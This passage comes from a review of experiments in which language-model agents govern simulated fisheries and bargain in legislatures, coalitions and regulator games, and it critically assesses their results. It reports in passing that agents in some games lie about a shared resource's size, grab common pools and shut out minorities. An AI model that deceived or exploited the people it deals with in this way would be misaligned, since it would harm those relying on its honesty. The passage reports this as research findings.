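In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents change the payoffs. After each harvest, the five agents deliberate, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. Software tests every proposal on a copy of the game and reports its effects. The agents then vote, and a law that wins a majority runs automatically in all later rounds. Laws can cap catches, fine offenders, move resources between accounts or expel a member. A cap removes the option of overfishing,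 and a large enough fine makes it unprofitable. In the example above, where the overfisher gained 5 tons and gave up 2, the fine would have to exceed 3 tons.

In Rehm's experiment, each agent also needed 7 units per round. An agent that caught less drew on its savings, and it dropped out permanently when they ran out. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, played five runs each, for 40 runs per condition in total. The main measure was the share of groups that completed twelve rounds without any agent dropping out.

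With a lake of 100 units, the sustainable harvest is 50 and the group needs only 35. Groups that could talk but not legislate succeeded in 21 of 40 runs (52.5 per cent), and groups with laws succeeded in 30 of 40 (75.0 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six comparisons (p = 0.211), so it is plausible but not yet established that self-government helps under abundance. Even in this easy setting, more than a quarter of the groups without laws lost either the lake or all their members.

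Self-government made no such difference under scarcity. When the lake's capacity shrank to 65 units, groups with and without laws both succeeded 5 per cent of the time. When it shrank to 56, the sustainable harvest was 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. One of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of the groups without laws did.

In the harshest setting, a group could survive by expelling someone in time. The agents often drafted laws to do this and then rejected them. Across all three settings, 16.9 per cent of proposed laws had a test report that named a victim. Only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of catch caps. Some of these rejections were reasonable. In the harshest setting, 91 of the 118 proposed laws that named victims would have removed two or more agents, though a healthy lake could have fed four and a depleted one fewer.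 The agents due for removal voted yes 6 per cent of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes 18 per cent of the time.

Rehm took one law from a run and varied what the ballot showed to find out what drove the votes. Approval was 8.3 per cent when the report named an agent who would be removed at once, and 54.7 per cent when the law postponed the removal to a later crisis and the report named nobody. Agents voting to protect themselves would explain only a small part of this gap, since approval was only about 14 per cent even when the ballot named a different agent. In a separate set of ballots under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time after one about self-interest. It is hard to infer a settled preference about sacrifice from these votes.

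Changing the resources worked better than changing the voting rules. Groups that started with a treasury of 100 units succeeded in eleven of the harshest games (27.5 per cent), and ten of those groups kept all five members by voting to share out the money. Allowing the models to reason at length produced the same success rate, but all eleven successful groups removed at least one member.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared constitutions that agents wrote by deliberation with constitutions that a search program found in advance and imposed on them. One of its three environments was a public-goods game for six copies of GPT-OSS-120B. It had no regrowing resource, but the question about rules is the same. The deliberating agents started with no rules and voted on amendments every ten rounds. The search program's constitution required agents to contribute all 10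 tokens and to spend a token punishing anyone who did not, which removes the profit from free-riding.

The imposed constitution scored 0.472 on an index of productivity, survival and lack of harm when the multiplier was 1.5, the value for which the program had optimised it. The deliberated constitutions scored 0.376. The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contributed token lost a quarter of its value. The imposed constitution still required full contributions and scored 0.477, while groups that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and scored 0.536. A rule that works well under one set of conditions can work badly under another, and members may notice this sooner than the designer does.

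Niranjani and colleagues also stress that none of 30 deliberating groups proposed punishment, which they attribute to the agents' reluctance to write rules against themselves. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only ten of those groups were playing the public-goods game. One of the deliberated rules the paper quotes is a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, which is a fine, even if nobody pays to impose it. The agents also had a selfish reason to avoid punishing others, because doing so cost money and an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds.

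### One agent with more power

Few real commons give every user an equal say. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker in which one of four players has more power than the rest. The agents share a pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds and cannot talk. In the game among equals, each takes between 0 and 30 dollars at the same time, in steps of 3. What remains doubles, up to 120, and the pool collapses if less than 12 remains. If agent i takes z_i and R is what remains after all have taken, its payoff for the round is

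z_i/3 + R/4

An agent that takes 3 dollars therefore earns 1 and loses 0.75 through the smaller remainder, a net gain of 0.25, while the other three lose 0.75 each. It gives up much less by holding back than it would in GovSim, where fish left in the lake earn nothing until a later month. This may be why GPT-4o-mini survived here but not in GovSim. The payoffs also mean that a sustainable harvest isn't necessarily good for the group. A total harvest of 60 a round keeps the pool full and pays the group 80, but taking nothing would pay 120. Among equals, GPT-4o's groups earned more than GPT-5's, 1,052 against 925, because they took less.

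Borah then changed the powers of one player. A boss has the same limit as everyone else but sees the others' choices before making its own. A king also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. Each percentage in the table is the share of five runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds, so a single run accounts for 20 percentage points.

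| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| **GPT-5** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **o3** | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **o4-mini** | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the study's eleven models, the survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent under a boss, 72.7 per cent under a king and 87.3 per cent under a king who could lie.

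A selfish king with any foresight would not ruin the commons early in the game. Suppose the three peasants take 15 dollars each, which leaves 75. A king who seizes it all earns 25, and the game ends. A king who takes 15 earns 20, the pool refills, and the king can earn 20 again in the next round, so seizing everything makes sense only in the last round. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the end and then a large share. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96 per cent of the remainder, and the pool collapsed in the first round every time. Yet when asked to choose between grabbing everything now and harvesting sustainably, all six models in the table answered at least 92 per cent of questions correctly. Huynh and colleagues found the same gap between answers and play in the collective-risk dilemma.

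The king may not be solely to blame. A peasant who expects a seizure does best to take its own 30 dollars first. The king's greed is measured as its share of what the peasants left, which can be high because they left little. The human experiment cannot settle this, because its 280 participants played only once, and taking the maximum is always the best response in a single round.

Rehm also tested groups with a dictator, an agent that could enact laws without a vote. Every expulsion bill in these groups passed, but only 15 per cent of the groups survived the harshest setting without starvation. The dictators also passed slightly fewer laws than the voting groups, so the result could reflect concentrated power, less legislation or both.

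### Promises that bind

Users of a resource can also change each other's incentives through private agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in four small dilemmas, none of which included a regrowing stock. One has the same structure as the two towns' choice about treatment plants. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

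A contract can make cooperation the best response to whatever the other player does. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2, it keeps only 1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and the lone cooperator ends up with 2 instead of 0. A mediator that can make players' decisions for them has a similar effect if it cooperates when both players delegate to it and defects when only one does. Repetition deters defection through the threat of retaliation. With an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, a defector gains 1 now but loses 1 in each later round, of which there are four on average, if its partner never cooperates again. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record, so strangers have to do the retaliating.

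Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played with instructions to maximise their own points. With no mechanism, they averaged 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average rose to 0.32 with reputation (0.23 when the record also covered the partners' earlier partners), 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediation and 0.80 with contracts. In theory each mechanism can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. For contracts and mediation, the agents proposed the terms themselves and voted on the proposals, and one good proposal was often enough.

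Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the models with higher payoffs spread. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the average rose above 0.99. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, selection by payoff had reduced cooperation because free-riders earned more than contributors. A working contract removes that advantage, but only if someone collects the payment at no cost, which is a strong assumption for a community such as a fishing village.

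### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how real communities deal with such problems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared field studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, and identified eight conditions. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), institutions that last tend to meet these conditions, and those that fail tend to violate them. These are patterns across cases, so they don't show which of the conditions help institutions last. Experiments with simulated agents could vary one condition at a time, but few have done so.

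| Condition | What tests with agents have varied |
|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries on who may use the resource** | A greedy newcomer (Piatti and colleagues) and expulsion (Rehm), but not an open lake against a closed one |
| **Rules that fit local conditions** | Shrinking capacity (Rehm) and a changed multiplier (Niranjani and colleagues) |
| **Users take part in changing the rules** | Directly, by Rehm and Niranjani and colleagues |
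| **Monitors who answer to the users** | A king who can misreport the stock (Borah), but no monitors whom the users can dismiss |
| **Penalties that grow with the offence** | Fines and expulsion, but not gradual against flat penalties |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | Open discussion only |
| **Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise** | Nothing |
| **Several layers of organisation for larger systems** | Nothing |

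The wording of the conditions closely follows *From Firms to Computation* (2025). The third condition has been tested most directly. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) states it more strictly, requiring that the people affected by the rules set them. Rehm's agents meet this stricter version, but their record under scarcity suggests that it is not sufficient.

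The simulations build in monitoring more often than any other condition. GovSim reports every catch accurately, whereas a real village has to pay guards, who may take bribes. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adds more enforcement to a simulated fishery by letting agents report one another and showing the group a list of banned members. Its fish also regrow more realistically, with the fastest growth at half the lake's capacity of 3,000. The lake can sustain a harvest of at most 225 a round, which is about 11 per agent in a group of 20, but each agent may take up to 100. Catches are still public, so the agents do not have to find out who overfished.

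Graduated penalties are harder to judge. Rehm's ballots suggest, weakly, that agents care about procedure. Support for expelling a peer fell by 28 points when agents read a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. A note that the expelled agent would die lowered support by only 10 points. But the bill on that ballot met none of the procedural requirements, so the agents may just have been following the rule they had read. A real test would let a group choose whether to warn, fine or expel an agent that overfished, and then measure whether that agent fished less.

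The last two conditions concern the authorities above the village, which matter most for public policy but are almost absent from these lakes. The closest equivalent is Rehm's software, which rejects laws that break its accounting rules and catch limits so low that they would force members into poverty. But Rehm did not vary these checks, so we cannot tell from the results how self-government fares when an outside authority interferes more or less. There is also no second village fishing downstream.

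## How do agents form coalitions and bargain under voting rules?

Any agent in Rehm's fishery could propose a law for a vote. Legislatures usually restrict that right, so a minister or committee chair decides the text and the other members can only accept or reject it. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) introduced the standard model of how much a member gains from the right to propose when each member votes in the interest of their own district.

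### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose three districts have 90 million euros to spend on roads. A random draw picks one district's representative to propose how to divide the money, and all three representatives vote. If the proposal gets enough votes, the game ends. If it fails, a new draw picks a proposer, possibly the same one, and this repeats until a proposal passes.

A representative compares the offer with what she can expect if it fails. Before the next draw, all three representatives are in the same position, so each can expect a third of the money, or 30 million. She should therefore accept 30 million or more and reject anything less. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so she offers one partner 30 million, gives the third district nothing and keeps 60 million. The shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

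These shares fit the expectation behind them. A representative has a 1/3 chance of proposing, which brings 2/3 of the money. With probability 2/3 someone else proposes, and she then has an even chance of being the partner who gets 1/3:

(1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3

Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer each of the other two voters 30 million to win their votes. That leaves 30 million for the proposer, so proposing brings no advantage.

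Delay can also be costly. If the sum is worth only a fraction δ as much after each failed vote, a committee of n members that needs q votes pays each partner δ/n, and the proposer keeps

1 − (q − 1) × δ/n

With three members and δ = 0.9, that is 0.7 under majority rule and 0.4 under unanimity.

The result depends on the assumption that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, a large and patient enough committee can sustain any division of the money as an equilibrium, because members can punish anyone who departs from it.

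### How people play it

People follow the broad pattern of the prediction but not its numbers. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment on the model up to 2018. The smallest possible majority was the most common winning coalition, proposers demanded more than other members, and most groups agreed without delay. But proposers take much less than the theory allows, even after many games, according to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020). Part of the reason may be that people do remember earlier rounds. Baranski and Morton found that members retaliate against a proposer whose offer failed and against those who supported it, so a proposer who expects this has reason to ask for less.

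The theory also predicts immediate agreement under both voting rules, but people depart more clearly from this prediction. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2015) found that first proposals failed more often under unanimity. More people had to agree, and a substantial fraction of them rejected anything below an equal share.

Conversation has opposite effects under majority rule and unanimity. In the majority-rule committees that Agranov's survey covers, members privately told the proposer how little they would accept and undercut one another for a place in the coalition, which raised the proposer's share. Under unanimity, members mostly wrote public messages about fairness, and the divisions became more equal and the delays shorter.

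There seems to be no published experiment in which LLM agents play the Baron-Ferejohn game. This is surprising, because the game is simple, its equilibrium is known and the human data go back to 1991. A comparison between agents and people would have to examine their strategies as well as the final shares. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people and GPT-4o agents reached similar outcomes in the same multiplayer bargaining game using very different strategies. The players traded with each other and did not vote, so the study did not test how agents use a majority.

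### Compromises that never reached the ballot

The nearest experiment to the Baron-Ferejohn game is by Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Three agents represent three constituencies, and the prompt tells each to get the best payoff for its own. One of them publicly requests a plan. Another, the proposer, picks the only plan that goes to a vote. If the vote fails, each constituency receives its fallback, the payoff it gets without an agreement. One game had these payoffs, and the last two columns assume that everyone votes for a gain and against a loss:

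| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Passes by majority | Passes unanimously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requested** | 51 | 58 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| **Offered** | 77 | 33 | 71 | Yes | No |
| **Another compromise** | 57 | 47 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| **Fallback** | 41 | 42 | 42 | | |

Under majority rule, the proposer's best offer is the plan that gives it 77 points, since the third party will provide the second vote. Under unanimity, the requesting party will veto that plan, so the best offer is the compromise that gives the proposer 57. This game required unanimity, but the proposer still offered the 77-point plan. The requesting party voted no, and the proposer got 41 points, 16 fewer than it could have had.

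Ali first compared the two voting rules with GPT-4.1 in every seat. It played 18 games under each rule, choosing from eight plans. Interests conflicted in 12 of the 18 games, and in each of those exactly one plan left everyone better off than the fallback. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two made counteroffers, and the proposer then chose a final plan. Ali ran this last stage twice, once showing the proposer only the plans the others had named and once adding their messages, which made no clear difference. The two runs gave 24 final votes per rule in the games with conflicting interests.

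Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, all at one constituency's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Over all 18 games, the worst-off constituency received about 5 points more (out of 100) under unanimity. The veto therefore protected minorities, mostly by producing deadlock. The proposers shared the fault with the other parties, who made 24 counteroffers under unanimity but never proposed the plan that would have helped everyone.

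Ali replayed these negotiations up to the final offer to test whether proposers could do better with help. This time the proposer was told how many constituencies each plan would benefit, reminded how many votes it needed, and instructed to assume that parties vote for gains. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, compromise offers rose from one to nine. Nobody voted on these offers, so Ali ran two further experiments with binding votes, using Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and menus of four plans like the one in the table. Each experiment had 60 games, and in each game two copies of the proposer faced the same payoffs and the same request.

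In one experiment, a proposer that saw the counts and a reminder of the threshold reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 37 games, compared with 1 game for a proposer that saw neither. The reminder alone might have caused some of this increase, so in the other experiment both proposers got the reminder and only one got the counts. With the counts, agreements rose from 6 of 60 to 31 of 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 18.8 to 58.5).

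The proposer with the counts did about as well as picking a plan at random would have. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a random choice would offer one of them in 30 of 60 games on average. Without the counts, the proposer did far worse than chance because it kept proposing the plan that benefited its own constituency most. The party that stood to lose had asked for a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, so a proposer that followed that request would have offered one every time.

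The number of agreements also overstates how strategic the proposers were. A proposer seeking its own payoff should offer the compromise that pays it more, such as the 57-point plan in the table. Proposers did so in 2 games without the counts and 14 with them. They offered the requested plan, which pays them less, in 4 games without the counts and 17 with them. That choice is defensible, since a party that has asked for a plan will almost certainly vote for it. But the counts marked both compromises with a 3, so a proposer could reach every one of these agreements by picking any plan with that mark, without thinking about votes.

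In the final experiment, the voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. But their task was much easier. Each voter saw its payoff from the offer beside its fallback, and Ali had chosen this model partly because it passed a test of such votes. The voters also did not see the others' payoffs at that stage, so they had little chance to reject a profitable offer as unfair, as people often do.

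Each study used one model for all three seats, and Ali tested the counts in binding votes only with Qwen and only under unanimity. All the payoffs were public, but a real minister rarely knows exactly what a bill is worth to each party. The single final offer matters even more, because in the Baron-Ferejohn game a member who votes no may be the next to propose, so a proposer has to offer more than members expect to get from later rounds as well as more than a fixed fallback. Some legislatures also let members amend a proposal before the vote. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that people under such a rule divided the money more equally but took longer to agree. An amendment would have let the requesting party put its own 58-point plan to a vote.

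### Voting on laws and leaders

In Hota and Jokinen's *NomicLaw* (2025), agents read a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a law, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. An agent scores 10 points if its proposal wins and 5 if the vote is tied. The winning text has no effect on later rounds, unlike the laws in Rehm's fishery.

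The scoring gives agents an incentive to vote for themselves. If all ten members of a group do so, the vote is tied and each scores 5. An agent that instead votes for a rival gives that rival 10 points and gets none. Universal self-voting is therefore a Nash equilibrium in a single round. It also earns the group 50 points, compared with 10 when there is a clear winner, so a group scores more if it never passes a law.

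The agents mostly did not play this way in groups of ten different open models. Gemma 3 voted for itself 3 per cent of the time, and Llama 3, the most self-interested model, did so 44 per cent of the time. Of the 120 rounds, 90 produced a winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and the older Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Self-voting was often much higher in groups of five copies of the same model, reaching 87 per cent for Llama 2.

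Hota and Jokinen see alliances and betrayals in the votes. Voting for a rival could be strategic if the rival returned the favour, but agents in mixed groups returned a vote only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if they had chosen at random among the ten proposals. In same-model groups the rate was 45 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random choice among five proposals. The mixed groups were twice as large, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of size. Another possibility is that the agents voted for the law they thought best. Their arguments appealed mainly to justice and legality, and an agent that votes on the merits is voting sincerely, however many points it earns.

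*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which worker agents choose how many hours to work and a planner sets the income-tax rates. The workers all run on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The simulation divides the tax revenue equally. In one version, the workers elect the planner by majority vote each tax year, after the candidates publish their tax plans.

With three workers, two repeatedly voted each other into office. Both kept a utility (a score that combines income after tax, effort and satisfaction with the taxes) of around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. Karten and colleagues interpret this as the tyranny of a majority. The pair resembles the two-member coalition in the Baron-Ferejohn model, except that in the model the excluded member changes from round to round because proposers choose their partners at random. A purely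 self-interested third worker could try to break up the pair by promising one of them a better tax schedule.

This interpretation rests on thin evidence from one illustrative run. The workers also differ in skill and in their attitudes to tax, so the third might have trailed the others under a neutral planner too. Running the same three workers with a fixed tax schedule would show whether that is so. No such majority lasted in a run with 100 workers. The planner changed almost every tax year, and total welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's plan.

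### Choosing whom to join

The votes so far had fixed committees. Game theorists use hedonic games to study how players choose partners. In these games, each player cares only about who else is in its group. Suppose towns A, B and C can share sewage plants. If A and B share one, each gains 3. If either of them shares one with C alone, both partners gain 2. If all three share one, it is crowded and each gains 1. A town on its own gains 0.

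An arrangement is Nash-stable if no single player would rather move to another group or be alone. If A and B share a plant and C is alone, the arrangement is not Nash-stable, because C would gain 1 by joining them, even though A and B would each lose 2. Putting all three towns together is Nash-stable, because a town that leaves ends up alone, but A and B would both gain if they left together.

Nash stability suits groups that anyone can join, but a party can't join a government at will. A weaker condition, individual stability, lets a player move only if nobody in the new group loses, so A and B can keep C out. Core stability requires that no set of players could all gain by breaking away together, which rules out the plant for three. Even with these conditions, a hedonic game ignores how players feel about groups they don't belong to. A party in opposition cares a great deal about which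 coalition governs, because it has to live under that coalition's laws.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* used Nash stability to test how agents sort themselves into teams for answering questions. Six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, started out divided into groups. In each round, every agent considered moving to another group, but only one could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The study ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods.

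When agents were asked only for their preference, 41.8 per cent of episodes ended in a stable arrangement. General step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4 per cent. Prompting agents to work through the members' abilities, how well these complemented each other, the group's likely performance and the cost of coordination raised it to 73.2 per cent. With this last prompt, agents also gave the same answer to a repeated question 86 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent.

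The researchers judged stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. A stable arrangement in this sense is one that the agents say they are content with, which may differ from one that serves them best. The paper has its own formula for what a group of k agents is worth to each member:

(average of the group's best scores in maths, facts and logic − 0.15 × k^1.3) / k

One of the GPT-4 agents has scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, which average 0.72. Alone, it gets that average minus a coordination penalty of 0.15, or 0.57. With its best possible partner, the average of the top scores rises to 0.75, but the penalty rises to 0.37 and the two agents split the rest, so each gets 0.19. All six agents get more alone than in a group of any size, so under the formula the only Nash-stable arrangement is for everybody to work alone.

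In one episode that the paper presents as a success, this GPT-4 agent left its group of one to join two others, reasoning that its maths would complement their knowledge of facts, even though the formula puts its payoff in the new group at 0.04. This may be partly due to the prompt, which asked the agent to assess coordination costs for itself. The formula may also be a poor guide to what groups are worth, because the mixed groups answered questions more accurately than groups built from a single model. But the 73.2 per cent figure does not show that agents chose their partners well. The paper argues that consistency matters more for stability than good judgement, and that an agent which consistently prefers the wrong group still helps to keep an arrangement stable.

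### Negotiating a coalition agreement

Parties in a coalition divide ministries as well as policies. In a parliament of 100 seats where two parties have 45 each and a third has 10, any two can govern together. If a large party governs with the small one, Gamson's Law, a rule of thumb from political science, predicts that the small party's share of the ministries will match its share of the coalition's seats, which is 10 of 55, or about 18 per cent. The Baron-Ferejohn model predicts a third, provided that each party is equally likely to propose, because the small party's votes are as necessary as any other party's. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, cite evidence that real cabinets are closer to Gamson's Law. According to Agranov, the Baron-Ferejohn model fits laboratory results better than Gamson's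 Law does, though not perfectly.

Simulations of coalition talks with LLM agents have so far tried to reproduce the policies that parties agree on, but not how they divide the ministries. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt, using GPT-3.5 and two small Llama models. The researchers took pairs of parties that had formed governments in Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal between 2011 and 2013. Two agents went through the parties' manifestos statement by statement. For up to three rounds, they could support a statement, oppose it, rewrite it or concede it in exchange for something else. The researchers then checked whether the simulation had correctly predicted if the real coalition agreement included all, part or none of each statement.

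They scored the predictions with macro F1, which averages accuracy over the three outcomes so that a common outcome does not dominate. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scores at most about 33. The GPT-3.5 agents scored between 36 and 53 across parties, averaging 46.5. The same model averaged 45.7 when it classified each statement without negotiating, and it scored higher that way for five of the twelve parties. So negotiation barely improved the predictions, even though the negotiating agents received feedback based on how well their results matched the real agreement. GPT-4 produced the labels used as ground truth, and no political scientist checked them.

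*Digital Pantheon* by Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) is a much more elaborate simulation of the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Van Mulders and colleagues considered ordinary chat models too agreeable to play a partisan, so they trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) for each party.

The researchers first had the model use each party's manifesto to write questions from imaginary citizens, answers in the party's voice, and rival answers that took an opposing position or avoided taking one. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, taught each version of the model to speak as its party. Direct preference optimisation then used the pairs of answers to make the party's answer more likely relative to the rival one. During the talks, a search program also gave each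 agent relevant passages from its manifesto.

Three agents represented the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld, the parties that formed the actual government. The N-VA's version of the model also played the formateur, the person who leads coalition talks in Belgium, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. The parties stated their positions on 22 policy areas, and the formateur drafted an agreement over four rounds. Van Mulders and colleagues ran the simulation three times and had another model, Qwen3.6, compare each measure in the drafts with the agreement that the Flemish government adopted in 2019.

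On average, 9.9 per cent of the simulated measures appeared in full in the real agreement, 35.9 per cent appeared in part and 54.2 per cent were absent. Education had the highest share appearing in full, at 23.2 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for finance and the budget. Many of the absent measures contained invented budgets, percentages or deadlines. Measures that contradicted the real agreement were also counted as absent. For example, one draft made a means test for social housing voluntary, but the real agreement made it compulsory.

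A program that copied sentences from manifestos, with no negotiation, might match *Digital Pantheon*'s result. Van Mulders and colleagues regard the 45.8 per cent that appeared at least in part as notable, but in Moghimifar and colleagues' data, between 21 and 78 per cent of a governing party's manifesto statements made it at least partly into the coalition agreement. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different countries and used different models as graders, but the Flemish simulation has no baseline of its own. Gemma 3 also dates from 2025, so its training data may include the 2019 agreement. No human expert has checked the grades.

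The study shows that a measure's source helps predict whether it appears in the real agreement. The real agreement omitted 47.2 per cent of the measures that the grading model traced directly to a manifesto, compared with 75.4 per cent of those that first appeared during the talks without any source. A user of such a simulation could discard the unsourced measures before knowing how the real negotiations ended.

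To measure influence, Van Mulders and colleagues gave a party three points for each of its measures that survived intact, two for a weakened one and one for a part in a joint compromise. The N-VA got 40.0 per cent of the points with 50.0 per cent of the coalition's seats, CD&V got 31.8 per cent with 27.1 per cent, and Open Vld got 28.2 per cent with 22.9 per cent. The simulated influence was therefore more equal than Gamson's Law would suggest if it applied to policies. It is hard to tell what produced the N-VA's lead, because it was the largest party and its model also wrote the drafts. In early trials an untuned formateur favoured the moderate parties, which suggests that the choice of drafter matters.

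The coalition held 70 of the 124 seats in the Flemish parliament and would have lost its majority if any of its three parties had left. Each party therefore had a veto, as Ali's representatives did under unanimity. But the simulation included no other parties, so the N-VA could not threaten to govern with someone else. It also assigned no payoff to a breakdown in talks, so Open Vld could not weigh a bad deal against going into opposition.

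## What happens when agents play regulators, firms and officials?

A regulator often knows much less about a firm than coalition parties know about each other from their manifestos. Suppose a food-safety agency wants a dairy to replace its pasteurising equipment. The dairy knows what this would cost and has a reason to exaggerate, to argue for a later deadline or a weaker standard. The two sides exchange offers, perhaps an extra year in return for weekly tests. The agency then has to check that the dairy is keeping its promise, but it cannot afford to inspect every day. If the talks fail, the agency can impose the standard and the dairy can sue, so each side's fallback depends on what it expects a court to decide. The two will also deal with each other again, and a dairy that lied about its costs will find it harder to get another extension. An agency that gave way once can expect the same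 demand from other dairies.

Regulatory bargaining combines hidden costs, offers and counter-offers, inspection, the threat of litigation and repeated dealings. (Firms can also send public comments on a draft rule, but these are not offers.) Experiments with LLM agents have covered most of these elements, though usually one or two at a time.

### Enforcement without bargaining

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, tested a game with three players: a company that develops an AI product, a regulator and a user. The developer complies with safety rules or breaks them, the regulator enforces the rules or is lenient, and the user either trusts and adopts the product or refuses it. If the user refuses, nobody earns anything, and the developer and regulator lose whatever they spent on safety or enforcement. If the user adopts the product, the developer and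 the regulator each gain 4. The regulator gains because, for example, taxes on sales pay for its work.

Compliance costs the developer c_P = 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator c_R = 0.5 in one version and 5 in another. A regulator that enforces the rules against a developer that has broken them imposes a penalty of u = 1.5, pays v = 0.5 to administer it and receives a reward b_fo from the government. The experiment varied this reward. If it is 2, enforcement is cheap and the user trusts the product, the developer (D) and the regulator (R) face these payoffs:

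| | Regulator enforces | Regulator is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | D: 3.5, R: 3.5 | D: 3.5, R: 4 |
| **Developer breaks the rules** | D: 2.5, R: 5 | D: 4, R: 4 |

No cell in this table is a Nash equilibrium. If the regulator enforces, the developer should comply. The regulator can then save money by being lenient, which makes it profitable to break the rules, which makes it profitable to enforce them again. The only equilibrium between these two is mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. Breaking the rules saves the developer c_P but costs it u whenever the regulator enforces, so the developer is indifferent when

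probability of enforcement = c_P / u = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

Enforcement costs the regulator c_R but earns it b_fo − v whenever the developer has broken the rules, so the regulator is indifferent when

probability of violation = c_R / (b_fo − v) = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

At these odds, the user should adopt the product. A safe product is worth 4 to the user, and an unsafe one is worth −0.4 or 0.8 depending on the version, so adopting it is worth about 2.5 or 2.9 on average and refusing it is worth 0.

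In equilibrium, raising the reward for catching violators from 2 to 4 lowers the probability of violation from 1/3 to 1/7. Surprisingly, the probability of enforcement stays at 1/3, because it depends only on the developer's payoffs.

Buscemi and colleagues ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-4o in all three roles, then did the same with Mistral Large. GPT-4o's regulators enforced the rules more often when the reward was higher, so they responded to their own payoff, but not in the way the equilibrium requires. Its developers complied only some of the time, and its users mostly refused to trust the product. If an unsafe product is worth −0.4, refusing makes sense only for users who expect the developer to break the rules more than 91 per cent of the time. In the version where an unsafe product is worth 0.8, refusing never makes sense, because even an unsafe product is better than none. GPT-4o's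 users still tended to refuse in that version when enforcement was expensive.

The theoretical model used for comparison, in which successful strategies spread through a population, had mostly predicted trusting users, rule-breaking developers and lenient regulators. Mistral Large departed from this prediction in a different way. It behaved much like GPT-4o when enforcing took few points off the regulator's payoff, but when enforcing took off 5, its agents tended to trust, comply and enforce. A regulator facing a trusted and compliant developer gets −1 from enforcing and 4 from doing nothing, so Mistral's regulators gave up 5 points to police a developer that was already complying.

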